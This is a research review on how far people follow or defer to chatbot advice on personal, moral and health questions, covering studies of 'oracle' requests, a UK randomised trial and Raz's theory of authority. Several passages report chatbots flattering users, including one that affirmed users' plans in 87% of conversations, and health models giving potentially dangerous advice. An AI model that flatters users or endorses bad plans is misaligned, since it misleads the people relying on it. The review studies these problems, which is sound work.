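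Most patients who take a prescribed drug defer to their doctor about which drug to take, but they still act for a reason. Hills reports an argument by the philosopher Markovits that a doctor's instruction to take a medicine gives the patient a good reason to take it. But this is a reason to believe the doctor, and the patient may know nothing of the doctor's own reasons for choosing that drug. A person can decide carefully whom to believe and still defer to them afterwards.

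A prescription can also contain a value judgement, such as that relief from pain is worth feeling drowsy all day. The patient can defer about what the drug does and still make that judgement themselves. Howell's three kinds of moral deference help separate such cases. In empirical deference, a person relies on the adviser only for facts, such as what a divorce would cost. In derivative deference, the person relies on the adviser to apply values they already hold. A woman might tell a chatbot that loyalty and her children's stability matter most to her, and accept its answer on whether to stay with her husband. In foundational deference, the person adopts a new value because the adviser endorses it, such as the view that no promise should outweigh personal happiness. Howell finds foundational deference the most troubling and empirical deference mostly harmless.

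Someone who tosses a coin over a job offer and notices their disappointment at the result is not deferring to the coin. The coin has no view of the job for them to adopt, and they use their own reaction to find out what they already wanted. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study by the computer scientists Cheng, Lam and colleagues of how people put personal questions to large language models, cites evidence that feelings about a coin's result reflect earlier preferences. They think oracles have always been most useful in this way. A chatbot can have the same effect on a woman who reads that she should stay with her husband and feels disappointed. But its reply is much more specific than the ambiguous answers of ancient oracles, and it includes reasons that might lead her to dismiss her reaction.

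An apology written by an AI is the hardest case to classify. A man who knows what he did wrong and wants only better wording has made the important judgement himself. If he asks only for an apology to his sister, the chatbot has to choose what he is sorry for and whether to offer an excuse. He may then notice that the draft blames his temper when the real problem was that he lied, and correct it. He defers if he sends the draft simply because the chatbot wrote it, without working out what he is sorry for.

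### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists mostly study advice through the judge–advisor framework, in which one person, the judge, receives advice and decides what to do with it. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that she needs 1,800 kilocalories a day, an AI advises 2,400, and she settles on 2,200. She has moved 400 of the 600 kilocalories between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 400/600, or 0.67. It would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure.

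*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the first estimate is essential because a final answer can be close to the advice for different reasons. Someone who moves from 1,800 to 2,350 has a weight of 0.92. Someone who moves from 2,340 to 2,350 has a weight of only 0.17, because they nearly agreed with the AI to begin with.

The weight can also be read as a measure of relative confidence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers people who average the two estimates, weighting each by how precise they believe it to be. If *r* is the perceived precision of the advice divided by that of their own estimate, the weight equals *r*/(1 + *r*). A weight of 0.67 means that *r* is 2, so the woman has counted her own figure once and the AI's twice, giving (1,800 + 2 × 2,400)/3 = 2,200. As the weight approaches 1, *r* grows without limit, and her own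 estimate has almost no effect on the result.

That limit resembles preemption, a term the philosopher Lange (2025) uses in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. In preemption, an AI's output replaces the user's own reasons. Lange contrasts this with a "total evidence" view, on which the user adds the output to those reasons and weighs them together. But preemption concerns how people use their reasons, and the weight measures only how far their answers move. The woman would get the same 0.67 if the AI had reminded her that her job involves heavy lifting and she had redone the sum herself.

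The ratio can also exaggerate small changes when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 2,390 calories, hears 2,400 and ends at 2,370 has a weight of −2, although they have changed their answer by only 20 calories.

The measure can't be applied to "should I leave him?", because there is no numerical distance between answers such as leaving, staying, waiting until the children are older and seeing a counsellor. Researchers can instead count how often people switch from their first answer to the adviser's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. But many people ask because they have no first answer to switch from. A scale running from certain to stay to certain to leave would produce numbers, but it couldn't represent advice to talk to him first.

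Researchers usually define overreliance as relying on advice that is wrong or unhelpful, so they need a way to tell which advice that is. They can check a calorie count, but if a woman leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice, there is no agreed right answer to check her decision against.

### Requests for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying what people ask for. They use "oracle use" to mean asking an AI for the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal question. Harari used "oracle" for an adviser that leaves the decision to the user, but here the word describes a kind of request. They divide such questions into four tasks and pair each oracle role with a role in which the AI helps users reach their own answer. The table uses their examples.

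| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
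| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

They left out factual questions, fiction and business writing. They also left out messages in which people only described their feelings, since a user who types "I am feeling sad" may not want a verdict.

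Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted messages into these roles. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 219 messages themselves, and each matched the model on nearly three quarters of them. Agreement was lowest for the interpreter role. Of 30 messages the model put there, one researcher agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Some of the rest belonged to another oracle role, but one researcher judged that 12 of the 30 were not oracle use at all, and the other judged that 9 were not.

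The researchers applied the method to two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat, from 2023 and 2024, and the smaller ThoughtTrace, from 2026. In both, oracle use made up over 90% of requests about beliefs, which asked the AI to interpret people or judge conduct. Among requests about actions, it made up about 45% of those about what to do and slightly more than half of those about what to write.

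The 90% figure partly reflects how people talk. Someone who wants to know whether a friend is upset will normally ask a chatbot "Is she upset?", just as they would ask a sister. Cheng and colleagues devised the non-oracle roles as counterparts to the oracle roles and did not assume that people already used the non-oracle roles much. Changes in the figure over time are more informative, because they compare the same measure at different points.

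### What the donated conversations contained

To follow individuals over several years, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that analyses a person's chat history and gives the researchers only labels and summary figures. Fifty-two Americans donated data on 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, of which 30,645 were personal questions in one of the eight roles. The donors were a selected group, since only 139 of the 932 people who began the survey qualified, mainly by using ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, and 87 of those did not complete the study.

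Oracle requests rose as a share of the donors' personal questions. The researchers compared each donor only with themselves, so the arrival of new users could not have produced the trend. The odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval: 20% to 63%). At that rate, someone whose personal questions were half oracle requests would reach about 58% a year later.

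But oracle use did not rise significantly as a share of all the donors' messages. Both results can be true if personal questions make up a shrinking share of a person's messages. The donors' total number of messages roughly doubled each year, and they asked for ghost-writing less and less often. When the researchers excluded requests for writing and editing, oracle use also grew as a share of the remaining messages.

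Interpreter requests grew fastest, but the AI that labelled the messages got this label wrong most often. The researchers noticed that it tended to choose "interpreter" because of a message's topic. If donors wrote more about relationships over time, some of the apparent growth could come from labelling errors.

From September 2024 to August 2026, the odds that a donor's message about relationships asked the AI to judge somebody's conduct, such as whether they had behaved badly, doubled each year. Requests for the AI to make a decision, such as whether to leave someone, did not change significantly. Most of the donors' personal questions concerned work or relationships, so the data are weaker evidence about diet and health.

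The trend in WildChat is less clear. The overall share of oracle use did not change significantly between April 2023 and May 2024. Among personal questions, interpreter and evaluator requests became more common and strategist requests became less common. Oracle use did rise among personal questions once the researchers left out writing and editing. WildChat overrepresents heavy users and cannot show what ordinary users did after May 2024.

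Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing their results, they ranked the roles by how often they thought they used them, and only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent one. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles.

In their written comments, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote of feeling "a little gross", and another attributed the habit to self-doubt. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would use AI less as an oracle. But 25 thought they were already using AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much.

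The wording may have encouraged some of this discomfort. The tool presented the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to prefer the first. Donors may also have understood the roles differently from how the AI applied them when labelling their messages. When asked how they would like an AI to respond to such questions, 24 donors wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their own thinking, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

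### Why people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 people, each of whom discussed a real decision about work or a relationship, such as whether to contact an old friend. They told about half that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Every partner was in fact a language model, and some posed as humans. People who believed they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others.

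This suggests that people expect verdicts from an AI more than from a stranger. But the models playing humans also wrote differently, which may have discouraged people from asking them for verdicts. The gap had already appeared by people's second message, after a single reply, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Among people whose partner was openly an AI, those who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to ask for a verdict.

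The chatbot's behaviour also seems to affect how often people make oracle requests. The researchers analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week trial, in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.4% of messages to the balanced one. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbots' behaviour caused the difference.

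Flattery is probably not the whole explanation, since the rate for the challenging chatbot was 5.5%. The flattering and challenging chatbots both gave more verdicts than the balanced one, and people may ask for more opinions when they are already receiving them. If so, replacing flattery with contradiction would not reduce oracle use. However, the rates differed by only about one message in a hundred, and oracle use did not grow significantly faster with any one chatbot than with the others.

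None of these counts measures deference directly, because people can ask for a verdict and then reject it. They can also ask for a list of options, which is not oracle use, and take the first one without thinking about it.

The 520-person experiment offers a limited check, because participants recorded which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who made at least one oracle request shifted by an average of 1.16 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.89 for those who made none. The verdicts may have changed people's minds, or undecided people may ask for more verdicts and shift more easily. But people who thought they were talking to an AI shifted no further than those who thought they were talking to a human (1.03 points against 1.06), even though they asked for verdicts nearly twice as often.

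## How often people follow AI advice

The most direct evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, from 2,302 British adults, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. About three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. The researchers have since extended the trial to 6,474 people.

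### The UK trial

Each participant chose one of three topics (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it and about their mood, well-being and background. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed the advice.

The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions in three ways. The instructions either stressed safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy, or said little about it; called for either actionable or general advice; and either included or left out the participant's personal details and answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight resulting versions (2 × 2 × 2). This design makes good use of the sample because researchers can test each feature on all participants, comparing those in the four versions that had it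 with those in the four that did not.

A ninth group, the control, talked about their hobbies and interests with a chatbot whose only special instruction was to stay on that subject. At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

The newer version, from August 2026, adds two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. 山下's article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026), gives its main results. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), also in Japanese, from ぱふぅ家のホームページ, adds the breakdown by topic and seriousness.

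| | First version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice, personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the group |
| Followed advice, hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Gap | 16.1 points | 19.2 to 23.9 points |
| Followed advice on health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Followed advice on relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
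| Followed advice on careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| Followed advice on the most serious problems | 62% | 64% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | Over 60% | Over 65% |

### Why the gap says more than the headline figure

In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though they had not brought it a problem. Some probably had, since a chatbot that talks about gardening will suggest things to plant. Others may have said yes to be agreeable to the researchers, or because they had done something that vaguely resembled a suggestion. People in the advice groups had the same reasons to say yes, so their 75.6% includes such answers too.

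The two groups differed by 16.1 percentage points. Out of every 100 people who discussed a personal problem, about 16 more reported following advice than would have after a chat about hobbies. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference is good evidence that the kind of conversation mattered.

But the gap does not measure how much advice changed what people did. Part of it may arise because the hobby chatbot made fewer suggestions, which gave its users less to follow. The subtraction also creates an error in the other direction by discounting real cases of following advice, such as a gardener who planted beans because the chatbot suggested it.

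A better comparison would be with people who had the same problems and got no advice, but the trial had no such group. Some participants would probably have taken the suggested steps anyway, yet could truthfully say they had followed the chatbot's advice.

The answers were also self-reports. A 20-minute conversation can contain a dozen suggestions, and somebody who tried one of them for two days could reasonably say they had followed the advice. ぱふぅ家のホームページ points out that the researchers did not check whether the advice caused the action or how far people carried it out. But the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, which may have lowered the figure.

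### Serious problems and high stakes

The trial gives only slight support to the idea that people follow a chatbot on small matters but ignore it on large ones. In the first version, participants and a language model both rated how serious each participant's problem was, and the researchers combined the two scores. People with moderately serious problems followed advice most often. The rate was lowest for the most serious problems, but it was still 62%.

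Other language models scored the stakes of the advice by how consequential it was, how hard it was to reverse and how much time it would take. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. In the newer version, the rate fell slightly as problems became more important. These findings are correlations, since the researchers could not ethically give people serious problems at random.

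Participants followed advice about health most often, then relationships, then careers. In the first version, only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. The three topic rates are all below the overall rate, which could not happen if all four rates covered the same people in the same way, so the topic rates are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

The trial cannot show whether people would have followed harmful advice, because a separate model screened every reply for it and had GPT-4o write a new one when it found any. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people in the first version and 73 of the 6,474 in the newer one would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

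The researchers also detected no lasting gain in well-being from following the advice. The two versions differ on the short-term effect. According to the first, personal advice temporarily reduced well-being. In the newer one, people felt better immediately after either kind of conversation, but those who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, well-being in both groups had returned to its starting level. People who said they had followed advice reported feeling better, but 山下 notes that this was equally true of those who had followed advice about a hobby.

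Happiness after three weeks is a coarse test of the advice, since seeing a dentist or asking for a pay rise can be sensible without making anybody happier that soon. But the result means that people following advice often is no evidence that the advice works.

### Personalisation and repeated use

Harari and others expected an AI adviser to have more influence if it had detailed information about its user. In the first version of the UK trial, giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The uncertainty interval for this difference is 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. People who talked to a personalised chatbot also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot had no information about them.

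Studying what happens as people get used to an adviser takes more than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For another, it received a summary of the earlier conversations. For the third, it received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events.

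After each session, participants said how willing they were to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions. At first, personalisation made them less willing. After the first day, the two personalised groups scored 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations below the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That explanation does not fit the memory group very well, because its chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. It did have instructions on how to personalise, which may have made its manner less welcome.

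Willingness then rose in all three groups, by about 0.08 standard deviations a session, and the gap between the personalised groups and the control group narrowed. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Repetition mattered more than personalisation, at least over five days. The study included only people who completed every session, and about one in ten had dropped out. If those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the rise would be smaller among users in general.

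The study contradicts the UK trial less directly than it may seem to. Akbulut and colleagues asked people what they were willing to do, while the UK researchers asked people weeks later what they had done. In the UK trial, the chatbot also had people's answers about the problem they wanted to discuss, which are probably more useful than a description of their personality.

A further test examined whether users became careless. Participants suggested alternative uses for a household object, with help from an AI that offered both plausible and impossible ideas. They believed that part of their pay depended on giving plausible answers. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, but this result was exploratory and may not replicate.

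After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In the control and memory groups, comfort with asking human advisers had fallen since the start of the study, while in the questionnaire group it held steady for friends and experts. If the decline continued over months, people would lose some of the outside opinions that could correct a chatbot's mistakes. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice rather than from the conversations.

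### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Psychologists disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much even before chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business course, and to choose whether to base their pay on the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence more quickly in a model that made mistakes than in a person who did.

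*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found nearly the opposite. Participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their estimates. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

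Dietvorst's and Logg's findings differ in large part because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's had received no feedback. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), people also trusted algorithms less with tasks they considered subjective, such as advice about dating.

Going by this older evidence, people should be reluctant to follow AI advice on personal questions, because such questions are subjective. But people also get very little feedback on this advice. Somebody who stays with a partner on a chatbot's advice never learns how leaving would have turned out, so they may not see the kind of error that puts people off AI.

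Newer experiments suggest that people's response to AI advice depends heavily on which human the AI is compared with. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a study in which 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations where a person sought health advice from a registered nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. They trusted the human nurse more, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it. If this holds generally, people are more likely to trust wrong advice that sounds like common sense than correct advice that sounds odd.

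*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from AI with advice from an ordinary stranger. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The human advisers were a weak comparison, since they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation and the AI wrote 525.

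Yet the advice made no significant difference to the donations. The average was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A statistical test gave weak to moderate support for no real difference between the groups. What people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave.

One explanation is that the AI gave people little independent advice to follow. It affirmed the user's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and almost never challenged them outright. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested to real users averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to each user's point of view. So a sycophantic adviser can be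 popular and have no effect on the average decision, because it approves of whatever each person was going to do. This approval is still a risk for people whose plans were bad to begin with.

The study also gives reason to treat the UK trial's headline figure with caution, because a user who carries out their own plan after the AI repeats it back to them will say that they followed the advice.

### Adopting wrong answers

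Deference is easier to detect when advice is wrong, because a person who adopts correct advice may have reached the same answer independently. If people adopt clearly wrong answers and do worse than people who had no adviser, the advice must have replaced some of their own judgement.

Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own intuition or reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, summarises Shaw and Nave's three experiments with 1,372 people. The participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p,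 but it costs 5p.

Participants could choose to consult an AI, and the researchers controlled whether its advice was right or wrong. Participants scored higher when the advice was right, but lower than people who had no AI when it was wrong. So some people gave up a correct answer, or never looked for one, because the AI offered a wrong one. Consulting the AI also made participants more confident, even when it had led them to a mistake.

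People can rely on a tool without surrendering their judgement to it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics practice, contrasts such surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a narrow task and keeps control of the problem. Someone who uses a calculator to add up the calories in a week's meals is offloading arithmetic. They surrender their judgement if they ask a chatbot whether their diet is good for them and accept the answer without examining it.

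The puzzle experiments are the closest match to deference so far, but an imperfect one. An AI can also mislead people with a plausible but bad argument, and people persuaded this way have judged the argument poorly rather than deferred. Participants also had little at stake in the puzzles, whereas someone deciding whether to move out has a strong incentive to think.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. This matters for personal advice because people often turn to a doctor or a friend when they admit they don't know.

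Research on false health advice has had similar results. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which 477 adults received incorrect health claims from a chatbot called Aida. They accepted the claims with more confidence when the chatbot had a chatty, humanlike style. Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so. A chatbot's style is not evidence for its health claims, so this effect is hard to explain as people weighing the evidence. People who believe a false claim in an experiment may not act on it, for example by taking the wrong dose of a medicine.

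### Moral advice

Moral questions are closer to the relationship decisions that people bring to an AI, but their right answers are often disputed, so checking whether people accept an AI's wrong answers is a poor test of deference. Researchers can instead have an AI recommend opposite answers to different people and see whether their judgements diverge.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. In their study, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), participants read one of its answers and then judged such a dilemma themselves. Their judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgement without it, but for many this cannot have been true.

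In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett report that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found the two equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the researchers also varied the quality of the AI's justifications, and few people adopted advice that came with a bad one. The 2025 experiment in which ChatGPT swayed people with or without a justification may therefore not mean that people ignore reasons altogether.

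The two results are compatible, because advice without reasons gives the reader no argument to object to, while a bad argument is evidence against the adviser. A woman may go along with a chatbot that says she should forgive her brother, but begin to doubt the advice if it adds that she should do so because he is older. People seem to reject reasons they can see are poor, but they do not insist on being given reasons. This protects them somewhat against an incompetent adviser, but much less against one that argues well for a wrong conclusion.

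Landes and colleagues also explain that being persuaded by an AI's reasons can improve people's moral understanding, while deferring to the AI can prevent that improvement or even reverse it.

### How much of the following is deference

No study yet shows what percentage of people defer to AI advice. In the UK trial, 75% of people said they did what a chatbot suggested, but that includes people who agreed with its reasons and people who would have done the same anyway. The gap of 16 to 24 points with the hobby group partly corrects for this, but it still mixes persuasion with deference. The rate of deference could also be higher than the gap, because some people in the hobby group may have deferred too.

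In a survey by the price comparison service Uswitch, 43% of British adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). The survey also found that 18%, or roughly four in ten of those who asked, had acted on such advice at least once without a second opinion. This was a commercial survey, and people who acted without a second opinion may still have thought carefully on their own. Among chatbot users, 21% said they now open up more to friends and family, and 16% said they open up less.

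People often act on AI advice, including advice on serious matters, and in laboratory studies some adopt an AI's answer in place of their own. Nobody has yet shown how often they do this with decisions about their own lives, so the evidence supports a weaker claim about how people follow AI advice than the displacement argument requires.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, comes close to the right design. In it, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to analyse data and then recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of several points where two choices were defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that choice. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

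On the analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because the coin was equally likely to pick either option. They chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the UK trial, because people who would have made the same choice anyway count equally in both percentages and don't add to the difference.

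Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence still does not show whether people were persuaded by the advice or deferred to it. Asking people for their reasons afterwards doesn't show this either. When the specialists justified their choices, 77% repeated the AI agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

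An experiment could test how much of the effect of personal advice comes from persuasion. Researchers would recruit people facing a real decision and record which way they lean and how strongly. They would then randomly choose which of two reasonable options to recommend to each person. For example, a man who wants to get fitter might be advised to swim or to run. Some participants would get only the recommendation, some only the reasons for it, some both, and some no advice. If the recommendation alone moves people nearly as far as the recommendation with reasons, persuasion can't account for most of the effect.

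Researchers would later tell some participants that the chatbot had mixed up their question with another user's, then see who abandons the recommendation. This test would miss some deference, because people often think up reasons for an answer after accepting it. Asking participants about a slightly different case would help to reveal this deference.

The researchers would also have to track what people do, for example through gym visits or messages sent, for months instead of weeks. Including a comparable human adviser would show whether the effect is specific to AI. The hardest limit is ethical, because researchers can randomly assign a chatbot to recommend swimming or running, but not to tell a woman to leave her husband. The method therefore works best for the decisions where deference matters least.

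## When deferring is reasonable: health, diet and relationships

Deferring is often sensible. Most people can't work out which antibiotic will cure their pneumonia, and insisting on choosing one alone shows no better judgement than taking the doctor's word. Whether deferring to an AI is equally sensible depends on how good its advice is, which is the subject of the displacement argument's premise about ability. It also depends on the decision, because some may be worth making oneself even when somebody else would make them better.

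### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz combined these two considerations in a test in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. He argued that people should normally treat someone as an authority if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following that authority than by following their own judgement. Raz wrote mainly about governments, but the test also suits experts.

An authority of this kind helps people act on reasons they already have, rather than giving them new goals. A woman with pneumonia has a reason to take the drug that will cure it, even if she has never heard of that drug. Her doctor's instruction makes her more likely to take it. A doctor who prescribed whatever a drug company paid him to prescribe would fail the test, however much he knew.

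The result can differ between people and subjects. In one of Raz's examples, most people have reason to accept the government's word on the safety of drugs, but an expert pharmacologist may not. An AI adviser could likewise pass the test for a patient asking about pneumonia, but fail it for her sister, who is a lung specialist, or when the patient asks about her marriage.

Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding correctly. If a matchmaker's choices led to slightly happier marriages than people's own choices, many people would still want to choose for themselves, because part of what they value in a marriage is that each partner picked the other. Hardly anyone places that kind of value on choosing their own antibiotics. People can accept Raz's whole test and still disagree about which matters fall under the exception.

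A good adviser is also of little use to someone who can't find out that it is good. Raz required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the test, and Placani criticises the theory on this point in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Someone who can't judge medical answers may not be able to judge who gives good ones either. They can at least rely on a doctor's licence, which a medical board can take away.

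Raz's most disputed claim is that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's statement that the authority's word "is not just another reason to be added to the others". One argument for this is that adding it to the others would count the same reasons twice. If a doctor has already allowed for a patient's weak kidneys when choosing a dose, a patient who lowers the dose because of his kidneys counts them again.

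Another argument for deferring is that it gives better results. Suppose again that the adviser picks the better of two options 80 times in 100 and the person does so 60 times in 100, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 44 cases out of 100, and the adviser will be right in 32 of these and the person in 12. If the person reconsiders these cases and sometimes sides with herself, she will usually be wrong to do so.

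The main objection is that people sometimes have much better grounds than usual for their own view. Suppose an adviser recommends penicillin to a woman who remembers nearly dying from it. If she is right 95 times in 100 about matters like this, she and the adviser will disagree in 23 of those cases, and she will be right in 19 of the 23. If she lets the adviser's word replace her reasons, she discards the information that shows the adviser is wrong. The "total evidence" view, which Lange contrasts with Raz's, avoids this by weighting the adviser's answer by its reliability. In ordinary cases the adviser's answer will outweigh hers and she will do what Raz recommends, but in the penicillin case her own reasons will outweigh the adviser's answer.

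Raz's partial reply was that people can notice a clear mistake without weighing everything again. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total must be wrong without redoing the sum. But a total that is wrong by several thousand may look fine. Raz's reply therefore helps with obvious errors, which are not always the serious ones.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to the test itself, arguing that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A neighbour who is brilliant with money does not gain the right to give orders about other people's savings. His objection is a serious problem for a theory of government, but less so for a theory of advice, since an AI adviser has no right to obedience and most people don't think it has one. The objection is compatible with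 the modest claim that passing the test gives people a reason to follow the advice but does not oblige them to.

### Health: what the models can do

AI models now answer written medical questions very well. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0, according to Becker's (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists a later score of 66.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although LLM Reference warns that Anthropic and OpenAI score the test differently.

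About a third of the test's examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included far more of the hardest conversations than a random sample would contain. The doctors' score of 43.7 therefore does not mean that they get most ordinary cases wrong. The scores are more useful for comparing models with doctors than for estimating how often either makes a mistake.

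A chatbot that gives good advice on average can also give dangerous advice in some cases. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a test in which 29 doctors helped to set the standard for 100 clinical cases. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, in 24.5%. These are rates of dangerous advice, not of injured patients. Whether they are a good reason to avoid asking a chatbot depends on how often a person's other sources would give equally dangerous advice.

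Many people need to decide how soon to seek care more than they need a diagnosis. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an early 2026 test of how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, judges this. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

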